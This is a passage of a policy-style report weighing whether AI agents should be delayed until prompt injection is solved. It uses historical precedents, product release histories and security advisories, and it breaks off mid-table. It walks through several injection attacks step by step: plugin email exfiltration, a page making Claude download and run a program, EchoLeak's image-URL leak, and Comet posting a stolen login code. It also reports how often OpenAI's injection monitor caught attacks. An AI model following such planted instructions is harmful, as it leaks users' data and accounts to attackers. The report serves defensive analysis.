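The dollar of benefit was invented too, and good measurements are scarce. Anthropic reports that among its business customers, users of auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed sets of code changes. This suggests what people give up when an agent must keep stopping for permission, one of the narrowest forms of waiting. But the evidence is weak. Customers chose the mode themselves, and those who chose it may already have been more productive. More code changes don't always mean more useful software, and Anthropic sells the product.

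An early release doesn't deliver all the benefits. CSIS expects many businesses to treat an activity they can't insure as if it were prohibited, so better security might get agents into wide use sooner than an early launch would.

Delay may also send people to less careful suppliers. Someone who can't get an assistant from a large company can set up an open-source one such as OpenClaw. Suppose the alternative causes five times as much harm per user as the careful company's agent would have. Withholding the careful version then increases total harm if more than a fifth of its would-be users switch. If the alternative causes only twice as much harm per user, more than half would have to switch.

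Within a single product, too, a precaution that annoys people can leave them with less protection than a milder one would have. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off. Gusto, a payroll company, adopted auto mode because constant permission requests were pushing its engineers to bypass the checks. People who bypass these checks may not lose much protection, since the testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands anyway.

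People who favour waiting can reply that this argument would excuse almost any release, because a company can nearly always point to a worse competitor. It also assumes that many users would make the effort to switch to that competitor. A large company can offer an agent to millions of people who would never have installed one themselves, and if few of them would have switched, releasing it adds to the total harm. The argument justifies a release only if the product is safer than the alternative and enough of its users would otherwise have chosen that alternative.

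### Precaution has risks too

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) gave the general form of this objection in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*. A strong precautionary principle would restrict an activity whenever it might be harmful, even if the evidence is speculative and the restriction is expensive. Sunstein argues that such a principle gives no guidance, because restrictions may also be harmful and it would therefore forbid them too.

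He describes two ways this happens. Strict testing of new medicines protects patients from dangerous drugs but keeps good drugs from patients who need them, so society loses what he calls "opportunity benefits". A restriction can also create "substitute risks", as when a country that bans nuclear power burns more coal. He thinks people overlook these drawbacks partly because a loss feels worse than a missed gain of the same size, and partly because they focus on one danger and ignore the wider effects of controlling it.

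The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, another Washington think tank, applied a similar argument to AI three years before prompt injection had a name. ITIF (2019) complained of policies that were "too focused on preventing hypothetical worst-case scenarios". Researchers have repeatedly demonstrated prompt injection on real products, so it isn't hypothetical, although the size of the eventual losses is still guesswork.

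Both of Sunstein's costs apply to agents. Programmers may get less done while they wait for permission, and some turn the checks off. But he calls weaker versions of the principle, which only allow governments to act before harm is proven, "unobjectionable and important". A company that weighed the lost benefits and then withheld one permission from one kind of agent would not be applying the strong version he attacks.

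The condition for ending a delay matters as much as how many agents it covers. One version of the precautionary principle that Sunstein lists, from the legal scholar Richard Stewart, prohibits an activity until its supporters show that it presents "no appreciable risk". Waiting for a guarantee against prompt injection comes close to this, even if the delay covers only a few agents. OpenAI and David C both doubt that anyone will ever find a complete fix, so the agents' benefits could be lost permanently, and Sunstein's objection applies almost fully. It applies much less to a delay that ends when independent tests put the expected loss below a stated level, or when ordinary software limits where the agent can send data.

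Estimating that loss requires probabilities, which may not be available for a new technology. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, considers what regulators should do without them. He warns that eliminating every worst case from AI would also eliminate "extraordinary gains". He thinks strong precautions make most sense when the worst outcome is much worse under one choice than under the other, and people lose little by avoiding it.

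There is a good case for waiting when an assistant reads a hospital's incoming mail and can send messages without approval. One attack might expose thousands of patients' records, while requiring approval would take the staff some time. The case is weaker for a coding agent that works on a copy of a project, on an isolated machine with no passwords. The agent can do little worse than ruin the copy, and without it programmers would have a good deal more work to do.

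## What happened when experts said earlier technologies should wait?

In 1974 biologists agreed to put off certain genetic experiments until they understood the risks better. In 2004 four computer scientists persuaded the Pentagon to cancel an Internet voting system. Estonia began voting online a year later and still does. Developers built websites without waiting for protection against SQL injection to become common, and years of break-ins followed.

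### The Pentagon's voting experiment

American soldiers abroad have often struggled to receive and return postal ballots in time. In December 2001 Congress directed the Department of Defense to test electronic voting as an alternative. The department commissioned SERVE, the Secure Electronic Registration and Voting Experiment, which would have let Americans overseas register and vote from any Windows computer with an Internet connection. An earlier trial in 2000 had involved 84 voters. The department expected SERVE to handle up to 100,000 votes in 2004, from 50 counties in seven states, at a cost of $22 million.

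In January 2004, four of the ten outside experts reviewing the system's security published their own report, before the full panel had finished. *A Security Analysis of the Secure Electronic Registration and Voting Experiment (SERVE)* (Jefferson, Rubin and colleagues, 2004) traced the main weaknesses to the Internet and the home PC. An attacker could infect voters' computers, imitate the voting site or overload it, and no change to SERVE would remove those dangers. The four examined versions that gave up some convenience for security, but found the same kinds of weakness in all of them. They recommended against attempting anything similar until the Internet and home computers were fundamentally redesigned or an unforeseen breakthrough occurred.

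They also warned that a trial without visible trouble would mislead people, because an attack could change votes without anyone noticing. Even if nobody attacked in 2004, later attackers would have more time to prepare and more votes to steal. Rehberger has since made a similar point about the clean records of AI agents.

On 30 January Deputy Defense Secretary Paul Wolfowitz decided not to use SERVE in the November election. Garamone (2004), in *Defense Department axing Internet voting plans*, reported that he would reconsider only if researchers could prove they could protect the integrity of the vote. The Department of Defense's internal report on the project, *Secure Electronic Registration and Voting Experiment*, gives a slightly different reason, that the public criticism could undermine confidence in the system. The department stopped the independent testing before it was complete.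 It still planned to run SERVE as an experiment without counting the ballots, but Keating (2004), in *Pentagon Drops Plan To Test Internet Voting*, reported that it dropped that plan too in March. The department therefore never found out how well SERVE would have resisted an attack.

Congress kept the requirement for a trial but allowed the department to wait for standards from a new federal election commission. In 2010 the commission adopted standards for a pilot, which covered voting kiosks that keep a paper record but not home computers. The research that followed included simulated break-ins and a comparison of the risks of postal and electronic voting, according to a review by FVAP (2015), the Pentagon's voting-assistance programme. The programme concluded that two years was too short to test, repair and introduce such a system. By then, Congress had used the defence act for 2015 to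 repeal the requirement. The decade of waiting had produced better ways to test voting systems but no breakthrough.

After the Pentagon cancelled a system designed with security in mind, Americans continued to return ballots electronically by less secure methods. Overseas voters could still use fax in 2004, and at least 31 states now allow some form of electronic return, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Balancing Security, Access, and Privacy in Electronic Ballot Transmission*. Some voters use email, and most email lacks even the secure connections that online banks rely on. The center accepts that electronic return creates weaknesses nobody can remove, but notes that some citizens could not otherwise vote.

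### A condition much like Willison's

*Securing the Vote* (2018), a report by the National Academies, the main scientific advisory bodies in the United States, recommended against returning completed ballots over the Internet. It also recommended against any future Internet voting "until and unless very robust guarantees of security and verifiability" were in place. This condition is close to the one Willison set for AI systems in 2022.

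The committee had considered the best partial remedy, end-to-end verifiability. In one version, each voter gets a receipt containing an encrypted copy of her choices. Before casting a real vote, she can spoil a ballot and check that its receipt matches what she chose. The system can't predict which ballots voters will spoil, so if it often encrypts the wrong choices, somebody will probably catch it. After the election, officials publish all the receipts, and anyone can check the count.

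But attackers could overload the servers and stop people from voting. A large group could also falsely claim that the system had changed their votes and destroy confidence in the result before experts could disprove the claims. The committee concluded that verifiability was not enough to secure Internet voting "even in theory".

People bank online despite similar weaknesses in their computers, but they can spot a false payment on a statement. A vote is anonymous and happens once, so election officials have trouble finding and correcting a false one. The committee preferred paper ballots with an audit, in which officials check randomly chosen ballots by hand until the chance of missing a wrong result falls below a set limit, so nobody has to trust the counting software. The committee also encouraged pilots of new voting technology, including verifiable systems that use paper, so it did not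 expect waiting alone to provide the missing knowledge.

### Estonia went ahead

Estonia has offered online voting since 2005. Its citizens have identity cards with digital credentials, which the United States doesn't issue to everyone. But they vote on their own computers, which Jefferson and colleagues had identified as the weak point.

For *Security Analysis of the Estonian Internet Voting System* (2014), Springall, Finkenauer and colleagues observed elections, read the voting system's code and attacked a copy of the system. They assumed that attackers might include dishonest insiders and foreign governments. One of them, J. Alex Halderman, urged Estonia to stop using the system "before the country suffers a major attack", according to a summary of his talk to the hackers' association CCC. More than 30% of Estonian ballots were cast online at the time. In the 2023 parliamentary election,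 312,181 voters, or 51.2%, cast their ballots online, according to InternetUA's *На парламентських виборах в Естонії можна буде проголосувати й зі смартфона* (2026).

Nobody has publicly shown that an attack changed an Estonian result. How much this proves depends on whether anyone would have noticed an attack, and Estonia has made some attacks easier to notice. For 15 minutes after voting, a voter can use an app to check that her vote arrived and shows her choice. If 5% of voters did this and malware altered 100 votes at random, the chance that none of those 100 voters would check is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. But the app can't confirm that officials later count the vote correctly, and it wouldn't detect malware that cast a replacement vote after the 15 minutes had passed.

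Estonia's system had serious trouble in 2017, when the government suspended the country's identity cards after the discovery of a security flaw that affected more than 750,000 of them. In Australia, researchers found severe vulnerabilities in New South Wales's online voting system in 2015, while the election was under way. The system received 280,000 ballots, and the authorities apparently did not know about the flaws, according to *The New South Wales iVote System* (2015). People did learn something from the live release, but voters were already relying on the system.

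Estonia has also refused one extension of online voting. On 29 October 2026 its electoral committee decided to allow voting from phones, after a public trial the year before. On 27 November the Supreme Court overturned the decision. Phone apps would have to pass through Google's and Apple's stores, which can alter the files and whose dealings with the state are not governed by Estonian law. Only the election auditor could independently compare the apps with their source code, and even those checks would be incomplete (Tähismaa, 2026, *Riigikohus tühistas otsuse mobiilhääletuse korraldamiseks*).

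According to Daily Baltic's *Court blocks mobile voting in Estonia's 2027 parliamentary elections* (2026), the court held that the risks of mobile voting could damage confidence even if no attack took place. It also found that the committee had not shown that a small possible rise in turnout outweighed those risks. Estonians can still vote by computer, using a system that has run for two decades. The court was also willing to let the app stores distribute the vote-checking app, which it considered less critical.

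### Seven months without certain experiments

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria, usually *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. Some biologists feared that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people.

In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* asking colleagues everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make toxins, that their strains lacked. The other would join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. The pause was to last until scientists had either evaluated the hazards better or developed adequate ways to stop the new molecules from spreading, so effective containment could end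 it even if nobody proved the experiments harmless.

About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed to replace the pause with precautions matched to each experiment's estimated risk, though they still ruled out a few experiments. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this approach into rules for the laboratories it paid for. The rules set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary laboratory practice to sealed facilities. Riskier work also required weakened bacteria, such as a strain that needed nutrients it was unlikely to find outside a laboratory.

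The seven-month pause gave scientists time to agree on containment, but much of the reassuring evidence came from work done under the new rules. In 1979, for example, NIH researchers reported that bacteria carrying a mouse virus's DNA were far less able to infect mice than the virus itself. The agency relaxed its rules over the following years. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that researchers had since carried out countless experiments without a reported incident.

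The precautions also hindered some research. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard had to take its work on the human insulin gene to a high-containment laboratory in England. The company Genentech built the gene from chemicals instead, which the American rules did not cover, and produced human insulin first.

### Websites that did not wait

SQL injection became public knowledge in 1998, when the magazine *Phrack* described it. Programmers could already buy or download database tools that supported parameterised queries, which keep a visitor's text out of the SQL command. Java's standard database interface had offered them since 1997.

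Many developers did not use parameterised queries. David C writes that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on databases but few had dealt with the risk. He credits a decade of break-ins and leaks for better defaults, and says the flaw is now rare in websites. The change was slow in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. Its original interface to the popular MySQL database had no parameterised queries. A newer interface offered them from 2004, but PHP's maintainers did not remove the old one until 2015.

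That year an attacker used SQL injection to reach the personal data of 156,959 customers of TalkTalk, a British telephone and Internet company. The UK's data-protection regulator fined the company £400,000 and found that basic precautions could have prevented the attack. SQL injection has also lasted longer in other software than David C's account of websites might suggest. In 2023 criminals used it to steal files from organisations around the world that used MOVEit, a file-transfer product. The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA responded in March 2024 with an alert urging software makers to eliminate the defect, which they had known how to fix for two decades.

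This history is a weak argument for having delayed the web, because developers already had a remedy for most cases, and a rule requiring them to use it could have prevented much of the harm at little cost. It better supports Anderson's point about incentives, since companies were slow to adopt even a cheap, effective remedy when their customers bore much of the loss.

### Where the comparisons with AI agents fail

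| Case | Who could enforce a wait | Protection available | Could anyone undo a failure? | What the wait taught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SERVE | The Pentagon | Paper ballots, or kiosks off the Internet | Hardly, if nobody noticed the changed votes | How to test systems, but not how to secure home PCs |
| Estonia | Government and courts | Identity cards and a vote-checking app | Partly, if voters noticed in time | Estonia did not wait, except on phone voting |
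| Recombinant DNA | Scientists by agreement, then funders | Sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria | Perhaps not, if an organism spread | How to contain the work; much evidence on the hazard came later |
| Websites | No single body | Parameterised queries | Companies could restore databases, but not recall stolen data | Nobody waited |

One official could cancel SERVE, and NIH could withdraw money from a laboratory that broke its rules. No single buyer or funder has that power over AI agents, because many companies sell them and people can also build them from open-source software. Companies could agree to a voluntary pause like the one in 1974, but they would have more revenue at stake than the biologists did.

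An election also justifies a stricter standard than most agents do. Altered votes can give a whole country the wrong government, and ballot secrecy helps hide the fraud. An assistant that leaks a mailbox may do permanent harm, but usually to far fewer people. The National Academies' demand for very robust guarantees therefore applies best to agents whose failure could harm many people at once without anyone noticing. For other agents, SERVE illustrates the risk of making release depend on a breakthrough, since the breakthrough may never come and people may use something less secure in the meantime.

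The graded rules for recombinant DNA are the closest precedent for what designers can now do with agents, which is to allow low-risk uses and restrict what riskier ones can reach. But attackers look for ways around an agent's defenses, and bacteria do not do this with a laboratory's precautions. Once researchers had shown that a weakened strain died outside the laboratory, they could keep relying on that result, whereas a model that resists today's injections may fail against a new one. Limits in ordinary code are more like the weakened strain, because they still hold when an attacker changes the wording. The good outcome with DNA is also poor evidence that agents are safe, because biologists in 1974 were worried about infections that nobody had observed, while researchers have repeatedly made real agents follow a stranger's instructions.

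David C warns that if developers build language models into most applications without planning for prompt injection, a wave of breaches may follow, like the one SQL injection caused. Those breaches might push companies to adopt the partial protections that already exist, as the earlier ones did with websites. But there is no equivalent for general-purpose agents of parameterised queries, which prevent SQL injection.

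## Who has held agents back, and for how long?

A company that refused to release an agent without a robust defence would still be waiting. The best-known delays have all ended. Most lasted between a few months and about a year and a half, and in some cases security is only the suspected reason.

| Product | What its maker held back | How long | Evidence that security was the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
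| OpenAI's Operator | The whole product | Unclear, probably a few months at most | A press report citing an OpenAI employee |
| Apple's personalised Siri | The main new features | 18 months after Apple announced the delay | An outsider's guess, while a leak from Apple blamed poor reliability |
| Siri AI on iPhones and iPads in the EU | The whole product, in one market | From September 2026, with no end date given | Apple's own statement, which the European Commission disputes |
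| Microsoft's Recall (not an agent) | The whole feature | 10 months | Microsoft's own statements |
| Anthropic's Chrome extension | Access for most customers | 4 months for paying customers, about a year for general release | Anthropic's own statements |

### Operator and its rival

Anthropic was the first of the two companies to release an agent that could operate a computer. In October 2024 it opened a public beta of "computer use", which let developers have Claude read a screen, move the cursor, click and type. The Stack's *Anthropic’s new AI model can control your computer* quotes Anthropic's warning that Claude might come across prompt injections while looking at computers connected to the internet.

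According to Sherwood News, Anthropic also said it had not waited because it wanted to start on any safety problems "before the stakes are too high", rather than introduce the feature later in a much riskier model. A clumsy agent will probably botch some of an attacker's instructions, but it can still steal email, because any agent capable of helping with email can also forward it.

OpenAI still had no such product in early January 2025, when the technology news site The Information reported that prompt injection had delayed it. Landymore summarises the report in *There's a Fascinating Reason OpenAI Is Afraid to Launch Its AI-Powered "Agents"*. OpenAI feared, for example, that an agent sent to buy something might land on a malicious page telling it to log into the user's email and steal her credit card details. Anthropic's "laissez faire" release had surprised some OpenAI employees, because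 Anthropic had done little more than advise developers to keep Claude away from sensitive data. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, said the company would have received "tons of hate" for doing the same.

It is hard to say how long this worry delayed Operator. The Decoder's *OpenAI is reportedly planning AI agent "Operator" for January launch* (2024) covers a Bloomberg report from November 2024 that OpenAI executives had told staff to expect a January launch. OpenAI kept to that schedule and released Operator on 23 January, so any long delay must have happened before mid-November. OpenAI released Operator three months after its rival released computer use, but that doesn't show that this worry delayed it, and OpenAI's launch announcement doesn't mention a delay.

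OpenAI did add protections before the launch, which it describes in OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025):

- Operator refused some tasks outright, such as banking transactions.
- It asked for confirmation before actions such as sending an email or completing a purchase.
- On email sites and other sensitive pages, it paused if the user stopped watching.
- A second model, the monitor, checked the screen for injections and paused Operator when it suspected one.

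OpenAI tested Operator on 31 injection scenarios that had worked on earlier versions. Without protections, it was susceptible in 62% of them. Warnings in its instructions reduced this to 47%, and the final model was susceptible in 23%. OpenAI reviewed the remaining failures by hand, found only one truly concerning, and reported that the monitor caught it.

The monitor detected 99% of 77 injection attempts by testers and raised a false alarm on only 46 of 13,704 harmless screens. But earlier, after one testing session turned up new attacks, the detection rate was 79%, and OpenAI needed a day to raise it. The lower figure is probably the better guide to how well the monitor would have detected unfamiliar attacks.

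Operator would have needed some of these protections before launch even if no attackers existed, so security doesn't account for all the work that preceded its release. In a trial of 100 ordinary requests, an unprotected version made 13 mistakes, five of them serious or hard to reverse, including an email to the wrong person. OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced this risk by about 90%.

OpenAI released Operator while conceding that resistance to attacks was "still an open research problem" and that it expected attackers to invent new injections. It limited the release to American subscribers on its most expensive personal plan. OpenAI said in *Introducing Operator* (2025) that it would widen access once it was confident that Operator was safe and usable at scale.

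Less than seven weeks later, OpenAI gave selected developers access to the underlying model, although it acknowledged that an injection could do more harm outside a browser. In July 2025 it built Operator into ChatGPT as ChatGPT agent. The Information reported that the agent had four million paying users a week at its peak. When OpenAI launched the Atlas browser that October, paying customers could use its agent from the first day. Nobody had found a robust defence in the meantime, but OpenAI had become more confident in partial ones or more willing to accept the risk.

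### A hunch about Siri

In June 2024 Apple promised a version of its assistant Siri that would draw on a user's messages and emails and act inside her apps. In March 2025 it said the features would take "longer than we thought". Willison (2025), in *Apple Is Delaying the ‘More Personalized Siri’ Apple Intelligence Features*, had "a hunch that this delay might relate to security". The new Siri would have had private data, tools, and exposure to emails and texts from strangers, which he considered the worst combination for prompt injection. He claimed no inside knowledge.

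A different explanation leaked within a week. An Apple executive named Walker told an internal meeting that the company had delayed the features because of quality problems, and that they worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time. Willison (2025) passed on this report by the journalist Mark Gurman in *Apple’s Siri Chief Calls AI Delays Ugly and Embarrassing, Promises Fixes*. In that post, he agreed that such a failure rate was unacceptable in a consumer product, and didn't return to his hunch.

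The leak is better evidence than the hunch of why Siri was held back, though it does not rule out security as another reason. A feature that fails at least one time in five when nobody is attacking it is not ready for release, so its maker need not decide whether it is secure enough. People who cite Siri as an agent held back because of prompt injection are relying on an explanation that the writer who suggested it described as a guess.

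Apple (2026) introduced the rebuilt assistant, Siri AI, that June. It can search a user's messages, emails and photos, look things up on the web and take actions across apps. It reached the public in September with iOS 27 for iPhones, according to Christoffel (2026), in *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone*. Apple had kept the combination that worried Willison. Before the release, Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* pointed out that the assistant would bring together all three parts of the lethal trifecta, and that no independent researchers had yet tested it in real-world use. After the release, Klosowski (2026), in *How to Limit What Apple’s New Siri AI Can Access*, wrote that its greater usefulness came "at the cost of deeper access" to personal data.

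Apple did not claim to have solved the problem either. In *Secure your app*, a June 2026 talk for developers, an Apple engineer called indirect prompt injection "an active research area" and advised developers to find out how exposed their apps were and reduce the risk. He recommended starting with deterministic safeguards because their guarantees are easier to check. He said Apple had used some of the talk's methods in Siri AI but did not specify which.

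The talk also explains how the phone decides when to ask for permission:

1. An app offers Siri an action, such as deleting a photo, and the action gets a risk rating based on what it can do.
2. Siri's model chooses that action while handling a request.
3. Before the action runs, a separate part of the system combines the rating with the current circumstances, such as whether outside content could have influenced the model.
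4. If the combined risk is high, the phone asks the user. If she declines, the action never runs.

The third step exists because a low-risk action can become dangerous. For example, an injection could make the model set a kitchen timer with new instructions in its label. When the user later asks which timers are running, the model reads the label and the attack continues.

On the iPhone, the check takes place outside the model that has read the attacker's text. This is an advantage over Operator, which relied largely on the model to trigger confirmations. In OpenAI's tests, the model did so in 92% of the cases that called for it, and an injection might make it skip a confirmation. But the iPhone's check still depends on a person reading the question, and Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

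Fox News reported that a team at RSAC Research manipulated Apple's on-phone model in 76 of 100 tests. The team told Apple in October 2025, and Apple strengthened its protections in a later update. The delay in releasing Siri AI therefore had some security value, even if security was not the reason for it.

### iPhones in Europe

Apple cited security as its reason for withholding Siri AI from iPhones and iPads in the European Union. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires the largest technology platforms to give competitors access on equal terms. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple argues that, as regulators interpret the law, launching Siri AI would oblige it to let any rival assistant read messages, make purchases and control other apps without the user's continued oversight. Apple warned that researchers had already hijacked AI systems to steal passwords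 and photos.

Apple proposed software called Trusted System Agent, which would stand between rival assistants and the phone. It wanted to launch Siri AI in the EU while introducing this software over 18 months, but the European Commission refused. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026), Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said Apple had merely asked for an 18-month exemption, during which no other AI agent would have had an equal chance with iPhone users. He said the decision to withhold Siri AI was "Apple's and Apple's only".

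Tsai (2026), writing on a blog about Apple software, doubted the security argument. People can already install iPhone apps that read their calendars and mail, and those apps can include AI. Because a mail app must connect directly to the user's mail server, it may get more access than the Commission wanted rivals to have. Tsai thought Apple's real aim was to make it hard to compete with Siri.

Apple's warning about hijacked assistants is accurate, but it also applies to Siri AI, which Apple released on iphones outside the EU and on Macs inside it. Apple objected to giving the same powers to agents it didn't control, rather than waiting until its own agent was secure, and this also served its commercial interest. Apple's intermediary might make rival agents safer if it limited what every assistant could do, but it is unproven and so a weak basis for an 18-month head start.

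### Recall and the Chrome extension

Microsoft's Recall shows what a delay can achieve when engineers know how to fix the problem. Microsoft announced the feature in May 2024 for a new line of Windows computers. Recall would take a picture of the screen every few seconds and let users search what they had seen. Security researchers found that malicious software running in a user's account could copy the searchable record, which might include passwords and private messages. Prompt injection was not the main concern, because Recall did not act on anyone's behalf.

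Microsoft first said it would leave Recall off unless the user turned it on. On 13 June 2024, five days before the planned launch, it withdrew the feature from general release and said it wanted volunteer testers to help make sure Recall met the company's standards for quality and security. Microsoft then encrypted the stored pictures, moved the sensitive processing into an isolated part of the computer, and required users to prove their identity before searching. Testers received the new version that November, and the general release began in April 2025.

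Microsoft needed less than a year to apply these established security methods, and the redesign closed the gap that researchers had found. But a person's messages can still end up in a friend's Recall archive without her consent, and the messaging app Signal began blocking Recall's screenshots in May 2025.

Anthropic delayed its Chrome extension in a different way. In August 2025 it gave the extension to 1,000 subscribers on its most expensive personal plans and opened a waiting list for others. It blocked the extension from some types of website, including financial services. By default, users chose which other sites Claude could visit, and Claude asked before it published anything, made a purchase or shared personal data, as Willison (2025) reported. Anthropic also offered a more autonomous mode but did not recommend it. In that mode, 11.2% of Anthropic's test attacks still worked, a rate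 Willison called catastrophic.

Anthropic said it wanted to get such figures much closer to zero before releasing the extension more widely, but it didn't name a target. In November 2025 it offered the extension to everyone on those expensive plans, the same day it released Claude Opus 4.5, a model that resisted injections better. Other paying customers got access in December, and general release followed in 2026.

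Of the five cases, this comes closest to a company basing the pace of an agent's release on its measurements. OpenAI's staff had thought Anthropic too relaxed in 2024, but in 2025 Anthropic spent months expanding a small trial, while OpenAI offered its browser agent to all paying customers at once. The comparison with computer use is not exact, since Anthropic had released that feature to developers, who could be expected to isolate it, and the extension was for people using their own accounts. Anthropic never said what rate would be low enough, so outsiders can't tell whether it met its own standard or relaxed it.

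### Telling customers to wait

Buyers can hold agents back even when sellers don't. In December 2025, Gartner advised blocking AI browsers because of several dangers besides prompt injection. Infosecurity Magazine lists some of them, such as an agent that books the wrong flight and employees who have the browser complete their security training for them. Gartner also objected that these browsers send the contents of open pages to the maker's servers. A complete defence against prompt injection would solve none of these problems, so a company that accepted all of Gartner's reasons would need to keep its block even after researchers found such a defence.

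Security Boulevard's opinion article *Gartner's AI Browser Ban* calls the advice futile. It argues that employees already paste confidential documents into chatbots and that people under pressure to get work done will find a way around any block. Agents are also now part of ordinary office software from Microsoft, Slack, Zoom and Google, and the article says "you can ban Comet and Atlas, but you cannot ban Microsoft." It recommends software that monitors and controls agents wherever they run, and names several products.

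This is a good argument that a browser ban isn't sufficient, but it doesn't show that a ban achieves nothing. Pasting a document into a chatbot exposes that document, whereas an agent in a logged-in browser may be able to reach and act in every account the employee has open. An employer can also restrict the agents in its office software, because its administrators decide which files and accounts those agents may use. The recommended products have limits too. David C tells buyers to beware of anything that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

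David C advises avoiding language models where the remaining risk is intolerable, but leaves the buyer to decide how much risk that is. His more definite rule is that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The rule came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista.

A stranger who emails the owner can't read her other messages, delete anything or write to her colleagues in her name. Under the rule, the inbox assistant shouldn't be able to do those things either once it has opened his email. It can still show her a summary, but it can't deal with her correspondence unsupervised. An organisation that needs an assistant to do that must make an exception to the rule and be able to tolerate the risk this creates.

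### Only low-risk tasks

The broadest official advice came on 1 May 2026 from cybersecurity agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States). CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies, announced the joint guidance as a set of recommendations. The guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, tells organisations to use agents only "for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. It also suggests looking for simpler solutions first, such as dropping a repetitive process that has little value.

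One of its examples explains the concern about access. A company lets an agent approve purchases and write to suppliers, and gives it wide access to the company's financial systems, email and contracts to avoid interruptions. An attacker breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's powers through it, and then changes contracts and approves payments. Nobody notices for some time because the logs appear to show a trusted agent doing its normal work. Each permission may have seemed convenient, but together they made the minor tool worth attacking.

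The guidance is less strict than a demand to wait, and it isn't entirely consistent. The restriction to low-risk tasks has no end date, but the conclusion says organisations should expect unexpected behaviour "until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature", and should put being able to contain and reverse mistakes above efficiency. It also tells them to deploy agents in stages, "beginning with" low-risk tasks, which implies they may later move to riskier ones. The agencies don't define maturity or say who would decide when these practices, methods and standards had matured.

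Much of the document covers work that is not low-risk. For example, it recommends human approval before an agent resets a system or deletes critical records, and says that the people who design or run the system, not the agent, must decide when approval is needed. An organisation that followed the restriction strictly would have little use for these instructions. The agencies evidently expected some organisations to use agents for more than low-risk work, and they write in the introduction that agents already support "mission-critical capabilities" in critical infrastructure and defence.

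### Did anyone comply?

There is little evidence that buyers followed any of this advice, none of which was binding. A company that quietly blocks an AI browser has no reason to announce it, so more may have complied than is publicly known. Still, most of the available signs suggest that buyers did not wait. Security Boulevard reports, without giving a source, that 60% of large enterprises had deployed autonomous agents when Gartner gave its advice. Many programmers also run Claude Code with its permission checks off.

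Low use of an agent is not evidence of caution. ChatGPT agent had four million weekly users, about 11% of paying subscribers, and fell below one million within months. The main reason, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users*, was that people didn't know what the agent was for or that it existed. Security problems, slowness and unreliability also contributed.

Companies that blocked Atlas saw OpenAI begin to withdraw it within nine months, but not because of Gartner's warning. eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026) describes the browser as one of several side projects OpenAI was winding down to focus on its coding agent, Codex, after falling behind Anthropic. At the same time, OpenAI was building Codex's ability to act on a user's behalf into another product, ChatGPT Work.

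## What happened with the agents that were released anyway?

Few sellers and buyers waited, so the warnings can now be compared with several years of experience. Researchers have hijacked many of the best-known agents, in some cases within days of release. As far as anyone knows, criminals have hijacked agents much less often, and the confirmed attacks caused much less damage than they could have.

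### Demonstrations from 2023 to 2025

In spring 2023, OpenAI introduced plugins that let ChatGPT use outside services such as web readers and email. That May, Rehberger showed that a web page read through one plugin could get ChatGPT to fetch one of the user's emails through a second plugin and send its contents to Rehberger. Neither plugin's maker had planned for the other, but ChatGPT could use both in one conversation. Zapier, the company behind the email plugin, responded by making users confirm such actions.

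In October 2024, two days after Anthropic released computer use, Rehberger used a web page to get Claude to give him remote control of the machine it was working on. Claude opened the page, downloaded a program, made it executable and ran it. A criminal could have read every file and used every account on that machine. Anthropic had advised developers to run Claude on an isolated machine with few privileges, which limits the damage but doesn't prevent the attack.

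In both cases the agent had to visit a hostile page. EchoLeak, an attack that the security firm Aim Security published in June 2025, needed only an email to someone who used Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's mail and files. It worked in four steps:

1. The attacker's email arrives, and the employee need not open it.
2. She later asks Copilot about a related subject, and Copilot retrieves the hostile email along with genuine documents.
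3. Copilot follows the email's instructions and writes confidential text into the web address of an image.
4. Her browser requests the image automatically, which delivers the text to the attacker.

The email got past Microsoft's filter for prompt injection, and the request for the image went through a Microsoft service that the browser's rules allowed. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers before Aim published and said no customers had been affected.

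AI browsers gave attackers more ways to get into users' accounts. In August 2025 Brave, which makes a rival browser, described an attack on Perplexity's Comet that began when a user asked for a summary of a page on the discussion site Reddit. Hidden text in a comment made Comet look up her email address, request a one-time login code for her Perplexity account, read the code in her Gmail, and post both as a reply. Anyone who saw the reply before the code expired could have logged in to her account. Brave found that Perplexity's first fix was incomplete and, after publishing, reported that the later one was too.

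OpenAI launched Atlas that October. Within days, the security firm NeuralTrust showed that an attacker could disguise instructions as a web address. If a user pasted the text into the address bar, Atlas treated it as the user's own request and could have opened a fake login page or deleted the user's files. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, wrote that his biggest complaint about the launch was the lack of detail on prompt injection. Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, then gave some detail and conceded that the problem was unsolved. OpenAI's longer-term response was the loop of automated attacks and retraining that it described in December.

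### Leaks through permitted channels

By 2026 many products had rules in ordinary code about where an agent could send data. Researchers responded by looking for a permitted destination that an attacker could also read. Willison reported four examples:

| Product, 2026 | What the rules allowed | What an attacker could get |
|---|---|---|
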